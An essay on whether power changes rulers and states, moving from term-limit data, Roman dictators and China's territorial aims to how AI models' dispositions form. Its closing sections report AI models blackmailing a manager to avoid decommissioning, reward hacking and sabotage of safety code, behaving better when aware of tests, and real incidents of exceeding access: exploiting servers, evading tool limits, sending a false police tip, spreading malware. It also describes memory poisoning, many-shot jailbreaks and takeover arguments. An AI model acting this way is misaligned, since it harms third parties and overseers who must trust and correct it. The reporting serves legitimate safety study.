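What new rulers say seems to be a poor guide to whether they will give up power. In 1986, Yoweri Museveni of Uganda declared that Africa's problem was "not the people but leaders who want to overstay in power." He is still president. He may have been insincere, or 40 years in office may have changed his mind, and his record fits either explanation.

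### Who gets counted

The figure of 36 countries could arise even if most presidents left on time, because those who overstay accumulate. Suppose ten presidents reach their term limit each year, and eight leave while two stay for another 15 years. After 15 years, 30 overstayers will be in office, although four in five presidents left on time.

To calculate how often rulers give up power, we need to count those who left as well as those who stayed. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) counts both among 644 heads of state with term limits since 1875. Of these, 292 left early, 281 left on time and 71 overstayed.

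| Who is counted | Number | Overstayed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every leader with a term limit | 644 | 71 | 11% |
| Those who reached the limit | 352 | 71 | 20% |
| Those who reached it, having taken office in a democracy | 160 | 15 | 9% |
| Those who reached it, having taken office elsewhere | 192 | 56 | 29% |
| Those who tried to overstay | 89 | 71 | 80% |

The second row is the most natural answer to how often presidents overstay, but it leaves out everyone who never reached the limit. Of the 292 who left early, 94 lost power by irregular means such as coups. If all 94 would have overstayed had they reached the limit, the share who overstayed would rise from 20% to 37%. Another 150 left early by regular means, mostly after losing elections. Including them, since they also gave up power, would lower the share from 20% to 14%.

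The Africa Center expected Madagascar's president to reach his term limit in 2028, but allAfrica reports that protests forced him out in 2025. He drops out of the count because we can't know whether he would have respected the limit.

The newer data have a similar problem. Sixty attempts on 234 occasions is 26%, so the figure of "about a third" must leave out some of the 234, presumably presidents who lost office before reaching the limit. The two studies also classify some of the same people differently. Versteeg and colleagues count Putin's move in 2008 as a successful evasion, while Ginsburg and colleagues count it as leaving on time. Neither study includes kings, or dictators who had no term limit.

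### Roman dictators

The Roman Republic repeatedly gave individuals near-absolute power and got it back. In an emergency, a consul could name a *dictator*, who outranked every other official for up to six months. In *Dictator* (2021), the historian Mark Wilson counts at least 85 appointments over three centuries. One dictator, Cincinnatus, supposedly left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after 16 days.

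No reliable source describes a dictator before Sulla who refused to leave when his six months were up. Livy writes that Camillus stayed for a year around 390 BC, but at the Senate's request. Official lists include four year-long dictatorships, but most modern historians think these were later inventions to fix the chronology. In 363 BC, Lucius Manlius took office to perform a religious ritual, tried to raise an army for a war instead, and resigned only when the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens, opposed him.

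The record of Roman dictators giving up power is less impressive than it looks. Romans wrote down the early stories centuries afterwards and preferred them to teach a moral lesson. Many later dictators were appointed only to hold an election, which gave them little opportunity to seize power. Those who commanded armies led citizens who wanted to return to their farms and had no reason to help their general become king.

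Sulla's soldiers had marched on Rome for him twice and depended on him for land. After winning a civil war, he became dictator in 82 BC, the first in 120 years, and his term had no limit. He had hundreds and perhaps thousands of enemies killed, and rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate. He then resigned, sometime between 81 and 79 BC, and retired to the coast near Naples.

Sulla's resignation was fully voluntary, because he could have stayed in power. But he had already got what he wanted, and he kept his protection. According to Appian, who wrote more than two centuries later, 120,000 of Sulla's veterans were living around Italy, and Sulla had freed 10,000 slaves in Rome. He had also barred his victims' sons from public office. Caesar, who later became dictator for life, reportedly said that Sulla's resignation showed he did not know the ABC of politics.

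### Washington and other rulers who retired

George Washington gave up power twice. In March 1783, some of his unpaid officers were talking about defying Congress, and he persuaded them not to. He resigned his command that December and went home to Virginia. He became president in 1789 and declined to seek a third term in 1796, although no law prevented it and he would probably have won.

Washington may not have been able to make himself king in 1783, because the army was breaking up and the states would have resisted. By 1796 he was 64 and tired of being attacked in the newspapers, and he had wanted to retire four years earlier. Still, he passed up opportunities to keep more power.

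Later presidents followed Washington's example for well over a century, though Ulysses Grant and Theodore Roosevelt both sought third terms after a break and failed. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, and a constitutional amendment made the two-term limit law in 1951. The political scientist Bruce Peabody has argued that the custom owed more to Americans' fear of concentrated power than to Washington. If so, later presidents left partly because they expected voters to punish them for staying.

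Autocrats sometimes retire too. The Roman emperor Diocletian stepped down in AD 305 after a serious illness and made his co-emperor, Maximian, retire on the same day. Diocletian stayed retired, but Maximian tried to return to power within two years and was dead within five. Both had given up the same office under the same arrangement, so character probably explains part of the difference, though Maximian also had a son who was claiming the throne and wanted his help.

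Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, resigned in 1982, apparently because he believed he was gravely ill. He handed the presidency to his prime minister, Paul Biya, but kept the leadership of the ruling party. The two men soon fell out. Ahidjo went into exile, and a court sentenced him to death in his absence. Biya was still president in 2026, aged 93.

### What leaving costs

Ahidjo's fate gives other rulers a reason to hold on. Suppose that staying in power is worth 10 to a president, a safe retirement is worth 6, and a failed attempt to stay is worth −10. If *p* is his chance of success, he gains by trying only if

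10p − 10(1 − p) > 6,

which means that *p* has to be above 80%. If leaving would put him in prison, which he values at −5, he should try whenever *p* is above 25%.

If both men also have a conscience, guilt lowers their payoff from breaking the rule by another 4. The president with a safe retirement will then never try, however good his chances. The one who expects prison feels the same guilt but will still try if his chance of success is above 45%.

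The political scientist Hein Goemans found in 2008 that leaders who lose office by regular means seldom suffer exile, prison or death, while those removed by force usually do. He and Alexandre Debs argued in 2010 that leaders' likely fate after losing office affects their decisions about war, because those who expect to fare well risk less by making concessions. In later work, which Versteeg and colleagues cite, Debs found that leaders are also more likely to step down if they know they will be treated well.

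Overstaying is risky. Of the 53 overstayers in Ginsburg's data who had since left office, 20 (38%) lost it by irregular means, compared with 8% of those who left on time. Overstaying may not have caused all of this difference, because countries where presidents overstay may be more prone to coups anyway.

Promising departing rulers safety is an obvious remedy, but their successors may not keep the promise. Abdel Aziz handed power in Mauritania to an old ally and was in prison for corruption within a few years. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in 2019 but remained chair of its security council until his chosen successor took the post from him during the unrest of January 2022. Immunity for a guilty ruler also gives the next one reason to think he can steal and retire in comfort.

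A ruling party can make departures routine when its other leaders want their turn. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party held the presidency for about seventy years, and from the 1930s its presidents left after a single six-year term. Ambitious politicians had reason to enforce the rule because a president who stayed would have blocked their rise. China's Communist Party seemed to be developing a similar custom when Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each gave up the presidency after two terms. But in March 2018, China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to let Xi Jinping stay beyond two terms.

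## Whether states want more as they grow stronger

While Xi Jinping was extending his time in office, foreign governments were asking what China would do with its growing strength. Other officials can refuse to help a president who overstays, but no authority stands above a state, so a state that becomes much stronger than its neighbours loses much of what held it back. Its leaders may then want more than before, or they may only pursue what they wanted all along.

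### Why strong states might expand

John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that every great power tries to dominate its region for safety. In his account, nobody protects states from one another and no government can know what its neighbours will intend in twenty years, so the safest course is to become too strong to threaten. Glenn Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, called this a major advance in theory but thought Mearsheimer's pessimism was not fully justified. If Mearsheimer is right, weak states already want dominance, and growth only releases the constraint that kept them from trying for it.

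Kenneth Waltz and other *defensive realists* start from the same insecurity, but point out that a state that grabs too much frightens others into allying against it. *The Best Defense*, in The National Interest, describes the disagreement as whether states struggle only until they feel reasonably secure or go on until they dominate. Waltz's argument shows that overreach is unwise, but governments still do it.

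Fareed Zakaria thinks a state's aims expand only with the power its government can use. Leaders can't spend a nation's wealth on warships unless they can tax it.

Other scholars think that domestic interests and ideas decide what a state wants. Jack Snyder proposed in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that groups who profit from expansion back one another's projects until the government has adopted them all, then persuade the public that its safety depends on those projects. Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019) found in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* that the less a state relied on income from land, the less likely it was to fight over territory and the more it invested in forces that could operate far from home. On this account, growing rich through manufacturing changes a state's aims but does not reduce them.

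### New aims and newly affordable ones

These theories are hard to test because conduct alone doesn't reveal aims. Suppose a government would accept losses of up to 10 units to take an island. While the country is weak, taking the island would mean losses of 30. After twenty years of growth it would mean losses of 8, so the government takes the island, though it wants it no more than before. A second government could always have taken a similar island with losses of 8, but would accept only 2. As its country grows, it becomes more ambitious and will accept 10, so it takes the island too. An observer would see both countries grow stronger and then take an island, but couldn't tell from that which government had come to want more.

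*Going the Distance* (Markowitz 2013) found that states send forces abroad more often, and farther, when they get richer or when sending them gets cheaper. Both governments in the example would fit that finding.

Better evidence would come from what leaders said they wanted before they could get it. If a state that has grown stronger takes only those things, its aims probably haven't grown, but they may have if it takes things nobody had mentioned. It would also help to know whether leaders will now give up more for the same goal.

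Private records are more reliable than speeches, but they often stay closed for decades and can mislead once they are opened. In 1930, American officers had a plan for invading Canada in case of war with Britain, but the plan doesn't show that their government wanted Canada. Records that mention no ambition are ambiguous too, because the leaders of a weak country may never write down a wish that seems absurd.

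### The United States

According to Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* (1998), the United States was the richest country in the world by 1885 but still a minor power. A review by FEE, an American free-market foundation, says he found 22 opportunities for expansion between 1865 and 1889, many of which the country declined. Presidents often wanted to expand but couldn't. Ulysses Grant, for example, tried to annex the Dominican Republic, but Congress stopped him. In Zakaria's account, the country expanded after power had shifted from Congress and the states to the president and the federal government.

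American leaders had long wanted much of the territory the country then took. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1823 that he had always thought Cuba the most interesting possible addition to the Union. In the 1880s, Secretary of State James Blaine named Hawaii, Cuba and Puerto Rico as the islands worth taking. In 1898 the United States annexed Hawaii, took Puerto Rico from Spain and occupied Cuba. The New York Review of Books points out that the earlier plans did not respond to any serious foreign threat, which counts against the view that states expand only for safety.

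The Philippines were not on Blaine's list. The navy attacked the Spanish fleet there as part of the war, and President McKinley kept the islands, though he reportedly admitted that he couldn't have placed them within 2,000 miles. The victory seems to have created the desire to keep them, much as the East India Company's directors came to like ruling Bengal after Clive had conquered it. But the desire for territory didn't keep growing. The Claremont Review of Books argues that the debate after 1898 amounted to a decision not to become an imperial power, and the Philippines became independent in 1946. American troops did occupy several Caribbean countries in the meantime, so the decision was mainly against annexing territory.

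Canada is the most striking case of restraint, because the United States sought less from it as it grew stronger. American armies invaded Canada in 1775 and 1812, when their country was weak. By 1900 the United States had about 14 times as many people as Canada, yet it left the long border between them unfortified.

Unfortunately, every theory can explain this. Mearsheimer can say that the United States already dominated its region and didn't need Canada, and Waltz can say that Canada was no threat. Markowitz and his co-authors can say that an industrial country gained more from Canadian trade than it would have from Canadian land. The aim also returned in 2025, when President Trump said repeatedly that Canada should become the 51st state. The balance of power between the two countries had hardly changed, so it can't explain why he wanted this when his recent predecessors did not.

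### Germany and Japan

After unifying Germany in 1871, Otto von Bismarck assured the other powers that the country wanted no more land in Europe. By 1913 Germany had overtaken Britain in manufacturing, and its leaders had spent fifteen years demanding a larger place in the world and building a battle fleet to get it. Britain responded by settling its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, as Waltz would have predicted. German leaders saw this happening but continued to expand the fleet.

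Jack Snyder argues that no single group in Germany wanted so many enemies. Steelmakers and the navy wanted the fleet, which alarmed Britain, while landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. Each side supported the other's project. The leadership had also changed when Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in 1890, so some of the new ambition may have been Wilhelm's own.

Historians have not been able to settle from the archives what Germany wanted before the First World War. In September 1914, five weeks into the war, the chancellor's office drew up a list of aims that included control of Belgium and a customs union across central Europe. The historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders had held such aims before the war. His critics replied that German officials wrote the list when they expected to win within weeks, and that the prospect of victory may have produced it.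 Nobody has found an equally detailed list from before the war. Many German officials also feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight, which gave them a motive for war based on the expectation that Germany would grow relatively weaker.

After 1945, West Germany and Japan again became two of the world's largest economies, and neither built nuclear weapons or tried to retake lost land by force. In 1970, West Germany agreed in a treaty not to challenge Poland's western border, and in 1990 the united Germany, by then larger and richer, confirmed the border permanently.

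This is strong evidence against the idea that wealth alone makes a state want territory. It is weaker evidence that the two countries would have stayed peaceful without constraint, because American troops never left either country. American protection also gave them the safety and market access they might otherwise have sought by force. Both have raised military spending sharply since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Neither had suddenly become richer, so fear explains the timing better than wealth.

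### Counting wars between rising and ruling powers

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* summarises 16 cases across five centuries, identified by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. Allison named the trap after Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and Sparta's fear of it.

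With only sixteen cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 93%, even if the cases were a random sample. They are not, and Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, objects to the selection of cases, to unclear definitions and to the omission of other causes of war. Historians may overlook rivalries that faded without a great war. If Allison had missed eight peaceful cases, the rate would fall to 50%. Hanania notes that Allison discusses the complaint that his data set is too small for statistics.

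A group at NYU repeated the exercise and found 21 cases, then excluded three that were mainly about religion or royal succession. Such choices can easily change the percentage of cases that ended in war. The trend over time may matter more, since three of Allison's four peaceful cases came after 1900, and both of his cases since 1945 were peaceful. Nuclear weapons are one possible reason.

In any case, a count of wars doesn't show that the rising states' aims had grown. A ruling power may have attacked first because it feared what the rising state would want later.

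### China's land borders

M. Taylor Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) examines China's 23 territorial disputes since 1949, of which China had settled 17. Britain and Portugal agreed to return Hong Kong and Macao, and China compromised in the other 15. The table shows the main land settlements for which Fravel gives both an area and a share.

| Dispute | Main agreements | Disputed land (km²) | China's share |
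|---|---|---|---|
| Burma | 1960 | 1,909 | 18% |
| Nepal | 1961 | 2,476 | 6% |
| Mongolia | 1962 | 16,808 | 29% |
| Pakistan | 1963 | 8,806 | 60% |
| Afghanistan | 1963 | about 7,381 | 0% |
| Soviet Union (eastern border) | 1991 | about 1,000 | 52% |
| Kazakhstan | 1994–1998 | 2,420 | 22% |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1996–1999 | 3,656 | 32% |
| Vietnam | 1999 | 227 | 50% |
| Tajikistan | 1999–2002 | 28,430 | about 4% |
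| Russia (river islands) | 2004 | 408 | 50% |

China received about 28% of the land in total in the 1960s settlements and about 10% in the later ones, when it was far stronger. The Tajikistan settlement accounts for most of that fall, and without it the later figure is 33%. China also transferred 1,942 square kilometres to Pakistan in the 1960s. So China drove at most a slightly harder bargain when it was stronger.

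Fravel argues that China's leaders compromised over territory when they were in trouble at home, for example after the revolt in Tibet and during separatist violence in Xinjiang. They gave up land in return for help, and Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China. If domestic weakness produced these compromises, a government with firm control of its frontiers has less reason to offer more. Fravel expected such control to make concessions to India and Bhutan less likely.

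He also found no compromise over Taiwan, which China's leaders claimed when the country was weak and still claim. Fravel (2007), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, concluded that most of China's uses of force in territorial disputes followed a decline in its bargaining position. A government that thinks its claim is weakening may be quicker to fight for it than one that expects to grow stronger.

### China at sea

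Around 2010, many American commentators decided that China had become newly assertive, perhaps because the financial crisis had convinced its leaders that the United States was in decline. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, checked seven events behind this belief. China refused to accept limits on its emissions at the 2009 Copenhagen summit, but it had held that position since the early 1990s. It protested slightly less strongly when the Dalai Lama visited President Obama in 2010 than when he visited President Bush in 2007. A widely repeated report that Chinese officials had called the South China Sea a "core interest", on a par with Taiwan, came from one anonymous source, and Johnston found nothing to corroborate it.

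He found that conduct had clearly hardened only in maritime disputes, and there the claims themselves had not changed. He also found no evidence that the top leaders believed power had shifted decisively. A reply, *Debating China's Assertiveness* (2014), objected that he defined assertiveness too narrowly. His definition counted only threats of clearly harsher consequences than before, so it would miss a state that quietly sends more ships.

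Andrew Chubb counted such moves in *PRC Assertiveness in the South China Sea* (2021), which covers 1970 to 2015. According to RSIS's *China's Grey Zone Strategy*, his data show only four years in which China did not advance its position at its neighbours' expense. The pace changed in 2007, when China began adding patrol ships rapidly. Chubb traces that change to capabilities the government started building in the 1990s to meet objectives it had set in the 1970s.

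This is the clearest example here of an old aim that a state later gained the power to pursue. The change also came a year before the worst of the financial crisis and five years before Xi took over, so neither can have started it. China's claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, shows that aims can also grow without power. The People's Republic first claimed the islands around 1970, when it was still poor, shortly after a survey suggested there might be oil nearby.

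### The dispute since 2025

Scobell and He (2026) argue that Americans debating China focus too much on its capabilities and too little on its intentions. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) tried to establish those intentions from 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi Jinping's speeches. They concluded that China is a status quo power with limited aims, most of which predate the People's Republic.

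Denny Roy, writing in Asia Times, answered that China's old claims were already so vast that little was left to add. He thinks they have grown modestly, most notably in Bhutan, and that the important change is how hard China now enforces them. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) collects several replies, one of which argues similarly that even if Beijing's goals are unchanged, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown."

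If patrols became cheaper, we would expect a state to run more of them even if it wanted the reef no more than before. A greater willingness to take risks would be better evidence that it wants more, because it could mean that leaders now value the same reef more highly. But it could also mean they think a stronger navy has made a clash less dangerous for them, and an outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right.

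Both Roy and Doshi's co-authors could be right without contradicting Kang about the age of the claims. A Filipino fisherman blocked by a coastguard ship has little reason to care whether it serves a new aim or an old one. The difference matters more for predicting what the state will do next, since a state with a fixed set of claims might stop once it has secured them.

The weakest part of Kang's case is its reliance on official statements. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, defends their use as evidence, arguing that a government that teaches its schoolchildren that it rejects hegemony will find it hard to contradict itself later. A reader replied that would-be hegemons rarely announce their plans, so official statements would look much the same whether or not China had such ambitions. If that is right, the statements are little evidence either way.

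Specific old promises are more useful, because we can check them against what a state later did. China declared in a 2000 defence white paper that it kept no troops or bases abroad. In 2017 its navy opened a base in Djibouti, beside one of the world's busiest shipping routes. China's trade had grown enormously by then, so its leaders may have acquired a new interest in protecting distant shipping, as Markowitz and his co-authors would expect. But China's leaders may already have wanted such a base in 2000 and lacked the means to run one.

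## How AI dispositions are formed and whether power could change them

AI developers can test where a model's dispositions come from by training two versions with one difference between them and comparing how they behave. Nobody can run a similar test on China's aims, because its rise can't be repeated with different leaders. A model's dispositions have three main sources, each of which resembles something that shapes people: the human writing that the model learns to predict, training towards a character that its developers have described, and reinforcement learning on tasks.

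### Human writing

Pretraining gives a model roughly what a culture gives a child, possibly including human decency. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that a model has to learn early what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so later training can aim at concepts the model already has. Natural selection couldn't do this with our ancestors, who had no concept of leaving as many descendants as possible and so couldn't want it directly. Understanding honesty doesn't make a model care about it, since a con man understands it too. Carlsmith argues only that having these concepts so early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives.

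But a model may also learn human patterns of corruption from the same writing. To predict the next page of a novel about a slighted palace guard, it has to learn how such guards behave. Even if Yudkowsky is right that corruption by power is a biological adaptation, which a model would lack, the model has still been trained on thousands of descriptions of the behavior that adaptation produces.

There is some evidence that models have learned bad conduct from pretraining, though probably from fiction about machines rather than histories of kings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses a fictional test in which an AI reads a company's emails and learns that a manager who is having an affair is about to decommission it. Claude models from 2025 often blackmailed him. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which they could not take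 actions. Kutasov and colleagues think that in this unfamiliar setting, the models acted as pretraining had taught them to expect an AI to act in a dramatic story.

Two experiments support this explanation. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs made misbehaviour less common, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

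The same model can be capable of both decent and corrupt behavior, and which it shows may depend on what its situation resembles. This is a particular worry with power, because an AI that gained real control over people would be in a situation unlike most of its chat training and similar to the plots of many novels.

### A described character

Anthropic's first attempt to stop the blackmail resembled the years of drill that the sultans of Cairo used to try to make soldiers loyal. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write thousands of scenarios much like the tests, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the responses in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Training on responses that also gave ethical reasons worked far better. So did training on conversations that looked nothing like the tests, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

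The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). A *token* is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
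| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice also improved the model's conduct more on a broader set of tests. This is encouraging, because a trait that appears only in rehearsed situations doesn't help when an agent gains new power.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

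Documents a model has read about its character can also affect what it learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in good conduct could end up with different values if they had first trained on documents describing different characters.

But a model can learn a character without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked a model what Claude believes and when they asked what the model itself believes. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that did much better on these tests. Similarly, a new employee's own values might differ from the company's.

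### Rewards for finishing the task

Like people at work, models trained by reinforcement learning learn from what gets rewarded. Training can reward the wrong thing because the program that scores a model's work may have flaws. For example, a model asked to fix some software might instead alter the test that checks whether the software works. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which a model learned reward hacking on real coding exercises. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat but not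 when it worked as an agent.

An earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar effect with narrower training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it wished for, while the original model gave none. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

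The Anthropic researchers likewise found that they largely prevented the wider misconduct by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in those exercises. So the action alone doesn't determine what a model learns. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats without permission also learns to act like the kind of character who cheats. Kipnis's supervisors may have changed similarly if using their powers taught them to see workers as people who work only for pay.

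### Whether safe motives have to be human

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce something much stranger than a decent person or a corrupt one. Carlsmith summarises the central argument of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in roughly these steps:

1. Current methods will give AIs a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such AIs want most is a world that humans would consider almost worthless.
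3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will produce such a world.

No AI in this argument becomes corrupt. This is release of constraint, not a change of values.

Carlsmith doubts the first step, partly because of pretraining. He also thinks that people who count strange AI failures as evidence that alignment is hard should count the many cases of good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier. But he finds it plausible that AIs will have fairly alien motives, and he grants this in his main reply.

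He argues that the conclusion follows only for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can. If we wanted to hand the universe to an AI and never correct it, its values would have to be almost exactly right. But developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI mainly needs to refuse to go rogue in the situations it actually meets, and its reasons for refusing don't have to be human. Image-recognition software makes some mistakes no person would, yet it can still be reliable enough to use.

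A colonel deciding whether to join a coup might stay loyal because he loves the republic, or because he could never bring himself to break his oath. Carlsmith wants AI to be something like the colonel who keeps his oath, who would refuse no matter how likely the coup was to succeed, even if he didn't care much about the republic.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that, for now, it is better to aim for an AI that accepts correction than for one with perfect values. But they think the attempt will fail, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Carlsmith admits that an AI with some long-term aims might try to get around its own scruples by looking for a plan that gains it power without technically breaking a rule. He also concedes that alien motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. He thinks relying on AIs that have such motives and are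 smarter than we are would be extremely dangerous, though less hopeless than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

I think Carlsmith is right that strange motives don't by themselves imply a takeover.

 But his reply depends on refusals holding up in situations that training did not include, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### How far good conduct carries over

Current models may already be as decent as ordinary people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considered whether he would trust the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection over those of a median human. He thought it was a close call and said he would probably pick Claude, but he was still very worried about later models.

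Seven months after Kutasov's encouraging results, another team at Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training generalised badly, and they tested their better methods mostly on smaller models and a limited set of scenarios.

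Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a good test score can be misleading. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 could also often tell when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses an experiment in which Lindsey's team altered the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness, and its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The alteration may have disturbed other things too, so the loss of test awareness may not explain the whole rise.

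Later models still misbehave in new scenarios. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

### Real websites

Some misconduct has also affected systems outside the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) lists four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

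IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact, but has restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing.

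Anthropic considers four earlier incidents much more serious. They happened in hacking exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

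Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But in a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic found that clearer evidence that the network was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Cressey's embezzlers had told themselves they were borrowing, and the model's claim that it was in a simulation may have served a similar purpose.

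Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal in these incidents beyond the exercise, or that it tried to hide what it had done. The incidents therefore differ from Caesar's march on Rome, but they show that an AI with unexpected access can do harm without wanting power, simply because it keeps trying to finish a task. They also show the limits of testing, since Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

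### A person in office and a model with fixed weights

A person in office changes every day. Subordinates laugh at her jokes, she gets used to having a driver, and her hormones may affect how she responds to power. Her brain stores some of this, so after ten years as a minister she is a somewhat different person.

A model with fixed weights starts its millionth conversation with the same numbers as its first, so flattery from the previous thousand users can't make it vain. If it behaves worse after its owner gives it control of a company's bank account, the new situation has prompted behavior it was already capable of, as when the same language models played a boss and then a king.

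Fixed weights also keep test results valid for longer. If a model gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*, or 0.1% after 3,000 trials. This figure applies only to situations like those in the trials. The same trials would be a weaker guide to how a new minister would behave ten years later, because she could change in that time.

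Within a single conversation, a model may still have something comparable to a mood. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) cites research that found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening or weakening these representations changed the model's rates of blackmail, flattery and reward hacking. This doesn't show that the model feels anything, but a frightening or frustrating situation might affect its conduct through them, somewhat as hormones affect a person's.

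Zare argues that real character requires continuity over time, so that episodes can add up to a history. On this view, experience can neither corrupt a model that starts afresh in each conversation nor make it wiser.

### How change could still enter

Developers increasingly want AI systems that learn from experience. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from learning only during training towards learning while people use the model. This and other developments could let a model's conduct change in at least five ways after it gains power.

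**Long contexts.** A model's *context* is all the text it can take into account at once, including its own earlier reasoning. In 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an AI answered dangerous questions. The more exchanges they included, the more likely models were to answer a real dangerous question.

Weaker evidence suggests that a model's own work can have a similar effect. The runs in Anthropic's hacking incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real. Long effort may have committed the original to its earlier interpretation. But the fresh copies also hadn't seen the instruction that there was no internet access, which could explain the difference without any drift. Either way, the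 effect ends with the context unless something saves it.

Many agents store notes in memory and read them in later sessions. An agent that managed a budget might record that nobody questions its spending, and act on that a month later even though its weights hadn't changed. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Zhaorun Chen and colleagues planted a few malicious entries in agents' memories, and the agents often took harmful actions when a trigger phrase appeared. This shows that memory can change conduct, but an attacker wrote the entries, so it doesn't tell us what an agent would write for itself after months of people deferring to it.

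**Continual learning.** If a developer keeps updating an agent's weights from its experience in use, the agent's values could change permanently, as a person's can. For example, the updates might reward whatever the agent's colleagues approve of, and colleagues who come to depend on the agent for their budgets may approve of everything it does.

The closest measurements come from ordinary retraining. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on a standard set of harmless instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%. The experiments on insecure code and reward hacking also show that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior broadly. However, all of these studies changed what a model was trained on rather than how much power it had.

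**Retraining on its own output.** Developers often train models on model-written text, and this can improve the models' conduct. In a study by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude wrote the advice conversations used for training, then rewrote its answers to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, compared with about 1% with it.

Repeated retraining can also lose some of what earlier models learned. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that when each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output, rare cases disappear first. They were not studying ethics, but examples of very powerful people showing restraint may be among the rarer cases in a model's training data, and so could be lost early.

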